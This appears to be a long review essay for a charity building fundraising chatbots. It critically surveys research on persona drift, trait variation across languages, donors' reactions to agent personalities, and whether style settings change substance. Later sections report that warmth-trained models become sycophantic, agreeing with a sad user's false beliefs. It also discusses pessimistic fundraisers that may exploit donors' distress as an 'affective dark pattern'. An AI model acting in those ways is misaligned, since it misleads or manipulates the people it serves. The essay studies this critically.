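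The user's manner also affects the traits a chatbot shows. In *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025), GPT-4o mini played users with one of 100 exaggerated personalities, such as "Chronically Cynical". Each of seven models played the chatbot, which had a service role but no assigned personality. Both sides took a 50-item Big Five test, exchanged ten messages each in one of 50 scenarios, and retook the test with the conversation in their context. The researchers ran 1,000 such conversations per model and correlated the user's trait scores with the change in the chatbot's.

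The chatbots tended to become more like the user. The average correlation between the user's score on a trait and the change in the chatbot's score was .38 for agreeableness, .34 for conscientiousness, .31 for extraversion and .27 for imagination (the test's version of openness). A correlation of .38 means the user's agreeableness accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the chatbot's changed. The correlation was weakest for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

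Xing and colleagues conclude that emotional stability is relatively resistant to the user. The chatbots' stability scores didn't follow the user's own stability, but they changed almost as much as the agreeableness scores, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 5.6 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Besides imitating users, the chatbots became more agreeable the less emotionally stable the user was (r = −.30), which might be desirable in customer service.

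In a separate experiment, Mistral Small 3 took the test after each of 30 replies. Extraversion and emotional stability changed mostly in the first five turns and then levelled off, while conscientiousness took up to ten turns to do so. If fading attention alone caused the drift, scores should decline slowly rather than change quickly and then plateau. A single slope over 30 turns would describe this pattern badly. However, the curves are averages over 100 conversations, so they could look flat even if scores were still rising in some conversations and falling in others.

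Some of the change may be in the test answers rather than in the chatbot's manner. When a model answers the test item "I am relaxed most of the time" with a cynic's complaints in its context, it may be responding to the cynic's words as well as its own. This problem is worse in the check on real conversations, where GPT-4o mini read 600 conversations between people and ChatGPT and took the test as if it had been the chatbot. It also estimated the users' personalities, so the same model produced both scores in each correlation.

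### Attempts to prevent drift

Gu and colleagues suggested repeating the persona prompt at intervals. If the cause is fading attention, this should help because it puts the instruction close to the next reply. It may do less to counter the user's influence. In 500 further conversations, Xing and colleagues told the chatbot in its prompt not to change its personality or imitate the user, but this did not significantly reduce the adaptation. Telling it to mirror the user did increase the adaptation, so the model could evidently follow an instruction to adapt more.

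The chatbots had no particular personality to keep. The instruction "Do not change from your default state" is vague, and "You are pessimistic" might work better. The simulated users did have strong personalities, and they showed no significant shift in response to the chatbot's initial traits. A vivid persona may have made them harder to influence, or the chatbots may have started out too similar for a correlation to appear.

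Fine-tuning may also help a persona last through a conversation. *Point of Order* (2025) compares prompted and fine-tuned personas of speakers in simulated civic meetings. One of its measures is how easily a classifier can attribute a turn to the right speaker. Between early and late turns, this measure changed by an average of .128 with prompts alone and .080 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons, but a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

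The fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, probably because the growing transcript increasingly resembled their training data. So drift doesn't have to weaken a trait. For a charity, this suggests training on whole conversations with donors, not just single replies.

### Tasks and roles

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, prompted agents to show the high or low end of one Big Five trait and put them in four situations with a neutral partner. In *ice-breaking*, the agent answered casual questions. In *negotiation*, it played a buyer demanding a refund. In the *survival* task, the two agents had to agree on which of five artworks to save from a fire. In the *empathy* task, the agent responded to someone in distress.

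A judge model rated the agents' traits. Its ratings differed most between the high-trait and low-trait versions in ice-breaking and the survival task, and less in negotiation and empathy. A classifier that saw only the wording, without the context, also separated the versions best in ice-breaking, but it did poorly on negotiation and, unlike the judge, on the survival task.

In negotiation, a trait could affect the outcome even when it was hard to detect in the dialogue. Highly agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40% of the refund they had asked for, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. The agreement rates are less informative because they are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only ten conversations per condition. The 20% agreement rate for highly agreeable buyers may therefore represent just two deals.

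The researchers also counted words with LIWC and found that the situation made almost no difference. Positive emotion words made up 10.3% of the agreeable agents' text and 4.6% of the disagreeable agents' text, both in friendly small talk and in the refund dispute. This is surprising, because an angry customer should use fewer positive words than someone chatting about hobbies. The table also shows the highly neurotic agents using fewer negative words than the calm ones, the reverse of what psychologists find in people, so its labels may be switched. These counts are therefore weak evidence that wording stays constant across situations.

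*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each part of a prompt affects the personality an agent expresses. GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer in an electronics shop. Its prompt set one Big Five trait high or set no trait, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. Each of the 54 combinations had 20 dialogues per language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the Big Five traits that the agent expressed.

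The statistic is omega squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of variance that a factor accounts for, corrected for the share that chance would produce. The table gives the English results in percent. The column for combinations adds up all the interaction effects, and the last column gives the remaining variation, which is between dialogues with identical prompts.

| Expressed trait | Trait prompt | Role | Emotional or rational style | Combinations | Between repeats |
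|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31 | 25 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | 9 | 41 | 19 | 24 |
| Extraversion | 21 | 19 | 27 | 8 | 24 |
| Agreeableness | 12 | 7 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Neuroticism | 68 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the style instruction mattered far more than the instruction to have the trait. A rational style made the agent seem more conscientious, and an emotional one made it seem more agreeable and less stable. The charity agents' reasoning styles differ in a similar way, so switching an agent from statistics to stories is likely to make it seem warmer and less organised, even if the rest of the prompt stays the same.

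The salesperson role also gave agents with different trait prompts similar overall profiles, except for the neurotic agent. Fundraising has much in common with sales, so traits that are distinct in casual chat may be harder to tell apart when an agent asks for money.

These percentages would change with the strength of the prompts. In casual chat, the neuroticism prompt pushed the score to the top of the scale regardless of style, and a milder prompt would have let other influences affect the score more. An agreeableness prompt cannot make an already agreeable model much more agreeable. The agreeableness ratings are also the least certain, because two judge models' ratings correlated at only .50, compared with .90 for neuroticism.

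### Languages

A charity that works in several countries also needs its agent to keep the same manner in each language. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the 60-item BFI-2 to five chatbots in English and Chinese, 30 times in each language. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026) reports that language alone could change the scores considerably. The study, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026, tested older models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

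Nagao and colleagues found smaller differences in dialogue. GPT-5.2's trait scores in English and Japanese typically differed by .30 to .50 points on a five-point scale. Two judge models' ratings of the same English dialogues differed by .28 to .57 points, so for most traits the choice of language mattered no more than the choice of judge. Neuroticism was the exception; for example, an emotional chat partner seemed more neurotic in English than in Japanese.

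The largest study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), covers 309,815 real conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. Claude labelled its own replies for 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then reduced the labels to four dimensions and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Two of the dimensions resemble the charity agents' traits. One runs from warmth to rigor, and Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. The other runs from deference to caution, and Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. As an example, Anthropic says someone might think their business plan is better or worse depending on whether Claude reviewed it in Hindi or Russian.

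Differences between the models were small. On the dimension from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were .14 and .09 standard deviations toward deference, and Opus 4.7 was .24 toward caution. Each model supplied a third of the conversations, so the share of variance between models is about (.14² + .09² + .24²) / 3 = .03, or 3%. Zierahn found the same share in questionnaire scores. Knowing which Claude model wrote a reply therefore does little to predict how deferential the reply is, although the models' averages over many conversations clearly differ.

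The remaining 97% includes labelling errors as well as real changes in Claude's manner. The Decoder, a news site, notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so a model from the same family judged the replies, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labels. If Sonnet 4.6 were more likely to label a polite Hindi phrase as warm than its English equivalent, some of the difference between languages would come from the labelling.

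### Variation as a fault or as adjustment

Tosato and colleagues regard variation as a fault. They warn that an agent used in therapy or teaching might change its stance within a session, and suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Han, Kwon and Gratch think the changes they observed are closer to how people behave. They draw on *Whole Trait Theory*, which defines a trait as a distribution of momentary states rather than a fixed level. An extraverted person, for example, is outgoing on average but quieter at a funeral than at a party.

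The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things. An agent has good reason to be less chatty in a refund dispute, but no good reason to describe itself differently when the questions in a test are reordered. Neither result supports a claim about all variation. The claim about architecture also goes beyond the evidence, since larger models were steadier and the study did not test how people's answers change over 250 question orders.

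In the experiment by Nagao and colleagues, only 7% to 32% of the variance was noise between dialogues with identical prompts. The rest followed the trait prompt, the role and the style. But predictable changes can still be inappropriate. A charity would not want its chatbot to be rude to a rude donor, even if the chatbot reliably became less agreeable with disagreeable users.

Comparing models with people also requires human data. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes* reports that people, like ChatGPT, show different personalities in different languages, which psychologists call *cultural frame switching*. But the university's researchers found that ChatGPT's personality also changed with the country of the English speaker it was addressing, in line with national stereotypes. That looks more like a guess about what such a user expects than the adjustment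 a bilingual person makes. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* reports that models also often lacked the patterns people showed in disputes.

Anthropic leaves open why Claude's traits vary between languages. Claude may be following the norms of each language, or its training may have worked better in languages with more data. Either could make Claude warmer in Hindi than in English, but only the first would be a reason to keep the difference.

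Drift toward the model's default is the hardest kind to defend as adjustment, because the designer's instruction hasn't changed and often the situation hasn't either. Some of it could still be adjustment, since the drift was strongest in dialogues with a goal, where an agent may do the job better without its assigned character.

Whether a change is a fault therefore depends partly on what the designer wanted, and a charity can decide this before testing. It might allow its optimistic agent's score to drop from 5 to 3 when the agent reports a death, but not because ten messages have passed or the donor writes in Hindi. It can then test both the optimistic and pessimistic agents several times in each condition, and check whether the change is larger than the variation between repeated runs and whether the two agents' scores remain as far apart as before.

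## Whether people notice the traits and act on them

An agent can show the same traits in every conversation and language without affecting the people it talks to. Donors may not notice that an agent is submissive, or they may notice and give the same amount. Genç and colleagues tested both possibilities with eight agents, one for each combination of attitude, authority and reasoning style. The agents raised money for a fictional charity, the Wildlife Protection Foundation.

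### Instructions for eight fundraisers

Each agent was GPT-4o playing a charity solicitor named Alex. Gu and colleagues had named the traits in their prompts and mostly left the wording to the model. This time the prompt also prescribed the content and the wording:

| Pole | Content and manner | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | data-driven authority | "we", "us" and "you", not "I" or "me"; no questions |
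| Submissive | apologies, hesitation, requests for help | "I" and "me", not "we" or "you"; many questions |
| Optimistic | constant hope, success stories | words from LIWC's positive-tone list |
| Pessimistic | loss and death, no mention of hope | words from LIWC's negative-tone list |
| Rational | statistics and research | more articles and prepositions |
| Emotional | personal stories, raw grief or joy | words from LIWC's emotion lists |

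The pronoun rules come from research on status. People of higher rank tend to ask fewer questions, and they say "we" more and "I" less than people of lower rank. All eight agents also had to keep their replies under 50 words, avoid naming their traits, and continue gently if the user reacted badly.

The study tested extreme versions of the traits. The prompt for the submissive, emotional and pessimistic Alex included instructions to "sob when talking about dead animals" and to ask for a donation while believing it was already too late for one to matter. Traits this strong should be easier to notice than the milder ones a real charity would probably choose.

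### A correlation of .99 over eight averages

Before involving participants, Genç and colleagues checked the agents' wording with LIWC. Each agent had ten conversations of ten turns with a simulated user that wrote only "tell me more", producing 800 replies in total. The researchers coded optimistic, authoritative and rational as +1 and the opposite poles as −1, then correlated these codes with the LIWC word counts.

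| Trait | Significant correlations | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | overall tone (.99), positive tone (.84), negative tone (−.87), anxiety (−.78) | |
| Authority | "I" and "me" (−.81) | clout (.65), "we" (.45), certainty (−.36), all-or-none words (−.04) |
| Reasoning style | numbers (.93), affect (−.94), emotion words (−.89) | articles and prepositions |

A correlation of .99 would be astonishing for 800 separate replies, and the p-values suggest that it describes something else. To get a p-value for a correlation r between n pairs of numbers, researchers calculate

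t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Genç and colleagues evidently averaged each agent's replies first and then correlated the eight averages with eight codes, because all the reported p-values fit n = 8. For clout, r is .65 and the reported p-value is .08. With n = 8, t is 2.1, which gives that p-value. With n = 800, t would be about 24 and the p-value would be practically zero.

Averaging many replies removes most of the variation between them. In an invented example, optimistic agents' replies average 80 for tone and pessimistic agents' replies average 20, so each group is 30 points from the middle, and single replies vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 30. The correlation over single replies is then 30 / √(30² + 30²) = .71. If each data point is instead the average of 100 replies, the standard deviation shrinks to 3 and the correlation rises to 30 / √(30² + 3²) = .995.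 A donor reads only a few replies, so the .99 correlation overstates how clearly they would see the trait.

With only eight averages, a correlation must also reach about .71 to be significant, so the result for clout is closer to inconclusive than to a failure.

The correlations show how far each cue reflects a single trait. A squared correlation is a trait's share of the variation among the eight agents, and in this balanced design the shares of the three traits and their combinations add up to 100%. Attitude accounts for .99² = 98% of the variation in tone, so authority and reasoning style hardly affected it. Authority accounts for only 42% of the variation in clout, and the other 58% must come from attitude, reasoning style, combinations of traits, or chance.

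Word counts are a rather easy test here because the prompt told the agents to use words from the lists that the software counts. The instructions that the agents failed to follow are more informative. GPT-4o did not use more articles and prepositions when told to, and it is not clear that its authoritative agents said "we" more often.

### Traits that hide one another

After chatting with one agent for three minutes, each of 193 people tried to identify its attitude, authority and reasoning style. They could answer "I am not sure", which counted as wrong. They were right about attitude 88.6% of the time, reasoning style 73.6% and authority 59.1%. Excluding the "I am not sure" answers, accuracy works out at about 94%, 78% and 65% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing between a trait's two options.

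These averages conceal large differences between the agents:

| Agent | People | Attitude right | Authority right | Reasoning style right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, authoritative, emotional | 23 | 96% | 57% | 78% |
| Optimistic, authoritative, rational | 24 | 92% | 79% | 83% |
| Optimistic, submissive, emotional | 25 | 96% | 24% | 76% |
| Optimistic, submissive, rational | 26 | 96% | 23% | 81% |
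| Pessimistic, authoritative, emotional | 22 | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Pessimistic, authoritative, rational | 23 | 65% | 96% | 49% |
| Pessimistic, submissive, emotional | 26 | 92% | 65% | 92% |
| Pessimistic, submissive, rational | 24 | 92% | 58% | 38% |

When a submissive agent was also optimistic, fewer than a quarter of people recognised that it was submissive. If attitude and authority were independent, the authority instruction would make about the same difference to people's impressions whatever the agent's attitude.

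The authority instruction changed people's judgments more for pessimistic agents than for optimistic ones. When the agents were pessimistic, 87% of people called the authoritative ones authoritative, and at most 38% said the same of the submissive ones, a difference of at least 49 points. When the agents were optimistic, 68% called the authoritative ones authoritative, and between 41% and 76% said the same of the submissive ones, depending on how many of the wrong answers were "not sure". The instruction therefore made a difference of at most 27 points for optimistic agents, and possibly none.

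Genç and colleagues suggest that an optimistic tone conveys confidence, which may make the apologies less noticeable. This is plausible for the submissive agents but can't be the whole explanation, because the authoritative optimists were harder to recognise than the authoritative pessimists. If optimism simply added confidence, the optimists should have been easier to recognise. Perhaps a flat statement that animals are dying sounds more commanding than a flat statement that they are recovering.

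Pessimism similarly made reasoning style harder to recognise. Only 43% of people recognised the pessimistic, rational agents as rational, compared with 82% for the optimistic, rational ones. Many people apparently interpret a statistic about dead animals as an emotional appeal, much as the human coders in *Persuasion for Good* did with a casualty figure. The 92% who correctly called the pessimistic, emotional agents emotional might have said the same of almost any pessimistic agent.

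The traits could overlap in the text itself or in how readers perceive it. For attitude, reader perception seems the more likely source, because authority hardly affected tone as measured by word counts, yet 92% of people recognised pessimism in a submissive agent and only 71% recognised it in an authoritative one. Each agent had so few users that its figure could easily be off by 20 points. The contrasts above combine two agents on each side, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

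A charity that asks for a cheerful and humble agent may therefore get one that donors find confident, and testing humility alone would not reveal this.

### What 360 people gave

Before the main experiment, Genç and colleagues registered their predictions that the optimistic, authoritative and emotional agents would raise more money and make a better impression than their opposites.

The 360 participants came from the EU and the UK, and all had given to charity before. Each chatted with one agent for three minutes, then imagined having €10 to spare and used a slider to show how much they would give to the foundation. In a second task, they divided €10 between the foundation and a charity they already preferred. They rated the agent and their own feelings only after both tasks.

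Donations did not differ significantly among the eight agents (p = .07) on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the donations and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Participants tended to give more to pessimistic agents than to optimistic ones. The reported p-value for this difference was .05, but the test statistic (3.73) corresponds to .053, slightly above the usual threshold. Attitude accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ranks. Authority, reasoning style and combinations of traits had no significant effect.

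This is weak evidence that pessimism increases donations. Genç and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and attitude was one of three traits they tested. Their results section calls the effect marginal and small, although their discussion says that participants "donated significantly more". The second task adds little support. The eight agents differed at about the .05 level, but no two differed significantly from each other. One pessimistic agent (submissive and emotional) got the largest share, and another (authoritative and emotional) got one of the smallest.

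The result is also only weak evidence that the traits make no difference. Genç and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium effects, and would have needed roughly 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The result for authority is particularly hard to interpret, because only 43% of the people who met a submissive agent in the recognition test noticed that it was submissive, and a trait is unlikely to persuade donors who don't notice it.

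### Worse moods, lower trust

The agents affected people's feelings much more than their donations. Differences between the eight agents accounted for 18% of the variation in how good or bad people felt, compared with 4% for donations. On a nine-point scale, a pessimistic attitude lowered people's mood by 1.85 points and their sense of being in control by 1.17. Both figures come from equations with interactions, so they probably apply to one combination of the other two traits rather than to all pessimistic agents.

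Genç and colleagues also report that pessimistic agents reduced people's emotional affinity with the cause. This interpretation is doubtful because the questions asked participants how they imagined animals might feel, and someone who has just heard about dying animals will reasonably answer that the animals feel terrible. Responses to separate questions about empathy with the animals and the charity did not differ significantly across the eight agents.

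The effects on people's opinion of the agent were smaller. On five-point scales:

- Pessimistic agents scored .22 lower than optimistic ones for trust and .37 lower for competence.
- Rational agents scored .36 higher than emotional ones for competence, contrary to the prediction.
- Submissive agents scored .21 higher than authoritative ones for benevolence, with a p-value of .05.
- Rational agents seemed the least risky of all when they were optimistic and the most risky when they were pessimistic.

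The three traits together accounted for about 6% of the variation in competence and less than 2% of the variation in trust.

People who rated the agent more highly gave more. In one analysis, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. In another, each extra point of empathy went with €1.89 more. These figures don't show that making an agent more trustworthy would increase donations. Participants rated the agent after deciding how much to donate, so someone who had just given €8 may have rated it kindly to justify the donation. People who like animals, or giving, may also be generous with both money and ratings.

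### Whether a bad mood raises money

Pessimistic agents may raise more donations even though people trust them less and feel worse after talking to them. Genç and colleagues suggest that the *negative-state relief* model, which Robert Cialdini and Douglas Kenrick set out in 1976, could explain this. In this model, helping others is rewarding, so people in a bad mood may help mainly to relieve their own distress. Genç and colleagues propose calling an agent that exploits this an *affective dark pattern*, by analogy with interfaces that manipulate people into choices.

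They offer the model only as a plausible explanation. They did not test whether mood caused the donations, and psychologists disagree about the model itself.

The data are also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the model. Across participants, each extra point of good mood was associated with €0.52 more in donations. If that relation were causal, lowering someone's mood by 1.85 points would reduce their donation by 1.85 × €0.52 = €0.96. People rated their mood after donating, so the correlation could arise because the generous ones already felt relieved. But the question asked how they had felt while talking to the agent, so relief would also have to make them remember feeling better during the chat than they had.

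A better test would record people's mood before they decide how much to give. It would also cheer up some of the pessimistic agent's users by other means before asking for money. If the model is right, those users should give less than the agent's other users.

The money was also imaginary. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give less when the money is real, but they argue from earlier research that the differences between groups should stay similar. That assumption seems less safe for this explanation than for most, since promising imaginary euros may not relieve much distress. Participants also spent only three minutes with the weeping fundraiser. Over several weeks, donors might get used to it or block it, and an established charity could damage its reputation by using one.

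### Which manner makes an answer credible

Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, studied how people decide whether to believe a chatbot that answers search questions. GPT-4 wrote three answers: landmarks to visit in Iceland, a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. It then rewrote each one in the manner of a person high or low in one of the Big Five traits.

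The study had 190 participants, about 38 for each trait. Each read screenshots of three answers on different topics (one high in the trait, one low and one unaltered) and rated their credibility from 1 to 7.

| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | .87 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | .63 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | .15 (not significant) |
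| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | .40 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | .41 |

People noticed every trait, in the sense that they rated the high version higher on it than the low version. Their task was easier than that of the people who met Alex, because they could compare several answers, while the people who met Alex had to judge one agent in isolation. Charities' donors will usually have to do the same.

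The effect of conscientiousness comes only partly from manner. The highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141, and the longer answers contained more information. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements, timings and alternative ingredients, while the careless one advised boiling the spaghetti until it was no longer crunchy. Byeon and colleagues found that conscientiousness still predicted credibility after they controlled for word count, but word count is a poor measure of how useful a recipe is.

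The researchers expected extraversion to make the chatbot more credible, but it made the chatbot less credible. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. In a second analysis, they predicted credibility from the traits people perceived rather than the traits GPT-4 was told to express, and the effect of extraversion was small and not quite significant (p = .06). The effects of conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism held up. This analysis is also limited because the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and its credibility, so someone who liked an answer may have given it high marks for everything.

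The neurotic answers are the closest to a submissive agent's. They were full of worries about the ingredients and tags such as "okay?" and "right?", and their credibility ratings were about .6 points lower. Alex's submissive versions also asked questions and apologised, but authority had no significant effect on how competent or trustworthy people found them, perhaps because so many people had not noticed the submissiveness. People may also forgive hesitation in someone asking for a favour but not in someone explaining a recipe.

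### A middle setting

Designers can set traits to a medium level instead of high or low. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) had 150 Americans spend up to ten minutes planning a day trip to New York with GPT-4o. The prompt set all of GPT-4o's Big Five traits low for 50 people, medium for 50 and high for 50, with neuroticism reversed so that "high" meant emotionally stable.

The medium agent scored significantly higher than the low one on all six ratings: intelligence, likeability, trust, enjoyment, human-likeness and intention to use it. Its advantage over the high agent was significant only for intelligence and likeability. Median likeability on a five-point scale was 4.0 for the low agent, 4.8 for the medium one and 4.3 for the high one. Rahman and Desai describe the pattern as an inverted U, which is reasonable for intelligence and likeability but less certain for the other four ratings.

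Someone "low" on all five traits is anxious, cold, disorganised, withdrawn and incurious, rather than faint in personality. It's no surprise, then, that people preferred the middle agent to the low one. They also preferred it to the high agent, even though the high agent was friendly, calm, diligent and lively. One participant found the high agent exhausting, "like a teenage cheerleader".

The experiment changed all five traits together, so its results can't show which one was too strong. Extraversion is a plausible candidate because it was the only one of the high agent's traits that made search answers less credible. For a fundraising agent, this would mean reducing its energy before its warmth.

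Rahman and Desai checked their prompts by giving GPT-4o a questionnaire under all 243 combinations of low, medium and high trait settings. Its scores fell in the intended range 92.3% of the time, and every miss was at a medium setting. These scores are the model's self-reports, which can differ from what people perceive. The participants' comments are better evidence that they noticed the settings, at least at the extremes. One said of the low agent, "It didn't seem to have much of a personality".

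They also asked whether people prefer an agent like themselves, as people had in the 1995 experiment with dominant and submissive computers. They measured the similarity between person and agent as

alignment = 1 − √(Σ(P − C)²) / √80

Here P is the person's score on a trait, C is the agent's setting (1, 3 or 5), the sum runs over the five traits, and √80 is the largest possible distance. Alignment correlated with likeability (.30) and trust (.29).

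Most of the apparent effect of alignment probably reflects which agent each person got. A participant with the sample's average scores would have an alignment of .80 with the medium agent, .62 with the high one and .34 with the low one. The medium agent aligns closely with nearly everyone, so anything that makes it popular will also make alignment look important. When Rahman and Desai controlled for the agent, alignment made a borderline difference to trust (p = .049) and no significant difference to intelligence, enjoyment, likeability or intention to use the agent. On this evidence, a charity would gain little from matching its agent to each donor's personality.

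### Letting people set the traits themselves

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let users adjust the personality of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Users had a slider from 1 to 5 for each of the eight dimensions that Kovačević and colleagues had proposed for GPT-3. One of these, subservience, is close to authority. At 1 the chatbot was assertive and might challenge the user, and at 5 it was fully obedient and always agreed.

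Sixty people used it for three tasks: talking through a stressful deadline, making sense of a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and planning how to lead a difficult team. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then change one slider after each of six turns.

GPT-4.1 had instructions to make differences between levels obvious, and the participants knew what they had changed. Even so, 15 of the 60 said the sliders had little effect. One wrote that "a notch or two was not always perceptible". Others noticed clear changes, such as a shift from nearly rude to respectful when they raised decency.

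After each task, participants ticked the traits they had found "noticeable or relevant". Depending on the task, 39 to 43 people ticked engagement but only 8 to 15 ticked subservience. This seems to agree with the poor recognition of authority in the charity study. However, the question combined noticeability and relevance, so someone who noticed subservience but thought it unimportant could reasonably have left it unticked.

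In the most common final settings, helpfulness was high for all three tasks, while emotional and intellectual depth was high for the deadline and nightmare tasks but moderate for the team task. Participants seldom changed decency or engagement much during a conversation, and they adjusted neuroticism, subservience and instability the most. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that designers should fix traits such as decency and engagement at a high level and leave traits such as neuroticism adjustable. It is less clear how participants adjusted the traits. For the deadline task, the researchers classify 63% of participants as explorers who kept experimenting in their results section, but write in their discussion that most settled on a configuration early.

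Participants' trust averaged 3.57 out of 5 before the study and 3.85 after it, a significant increase. But they rated their trust in AI systems in general the first time and in this chatbot the second time, and no comparison group used a chatbot with fixed traits. The increase could come from the sliders, from GPT-4.1, or from an hour of pleasant conversation.

One participant's comment suggests that a chatbot's personality can affect how users see themselves and other people, which none of these studies measured. While planning how to lead the team, this participant found the chatbot harsh and wrote that it was "affecting how I see my team and my ability to lead". They responded by favouring vibrancy, decency and subservience. A donor who meets a pessimistic fundraiser cannot adjust the fundraiser's traits, and would probably not choose pessimism if they could.

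## Whether a change of trait changes only the style

The optimistic and pessimistic replies to the hedgehog donor drew on the same facts. €20 pays for four days of care, but only the pessimistic agent mentioned that most patients need thirty. Both replies could be true and still leave the donor with different beliefs about what the money did.

Companies usually present an agent's tone as a matter of taste. OpenAI, for example, says a ChatGPT personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) cite OpenAI's personality settings as an example of the untested assumption that style and substance are independent. They point out that people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or tell white lies. A model trained on human text might learn these habits along with the warm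 tone.

### What ChatGPT's settings change

ChatGPT users can choose a base style: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. They can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. OpenAI announced these four settings in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI tells users in *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026) that they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe".

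OpenAI says the base styles don't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. It also makes the broader claim that they affect only how ChatGPT communicates. OpenAI adds that a style shouldn't carry over into everything a user asks for, so someone who has chosen Friendly and asks for Python code should get ordinary code.

The company's own examples only partly fit the broad claim. ChatGPT says that ants farm fungi in all seven styles. But when asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, it begins with "maybe" in Default, "Possible but limited" in Efficient and "not really" in Candid. When giving interview advice with less warmth, it recommends researching the employer and confirming the logistics, but the warmer example includes neither. These are short illustrations, so they are weak evidence of what ChatGPT normally does.

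OpenAI's descriptions also go beyond tone. Candid is supposed to point out risks and gaps, which is a matter of content. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent’s personality* says that personality instructions help control "decision-making style".

### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training a model to be warmer changes only its style. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to make them warmer. The instructions, included in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required GPT-4o to preserve every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and informal language. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

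Warmth and attitude are different traits, since an agent can be kind and gloomy. But they overlap, because warm agents and optimistic agents both tend to reassure people.

The original and warm versions answered 500 questions from each of three tests, on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for general knowledge.

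Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, estimated from a logistic regression in which its coefficient was .427. That coefficient multiplies the odds of an error by e^.427 ≈ 1.53. A model that is wrong 20% of the time has odds of .20 / .80 = .25. Warmth training would raise them to .38, an error rate of about 28%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the error rate would rise to about 7.5%, which is only 2.5 points higher but means about 50% more errors.

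The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. That range is well above these averages, so it presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions, for example about the user's feelings or a wrong answer the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made than the originals. The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little.

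| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness increased the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example from the study, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's public summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a medical example. Most models will explain that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

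### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

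The researchers also trained three models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions, so fine-tuning in itself does not explain the warm models' higher error rates.

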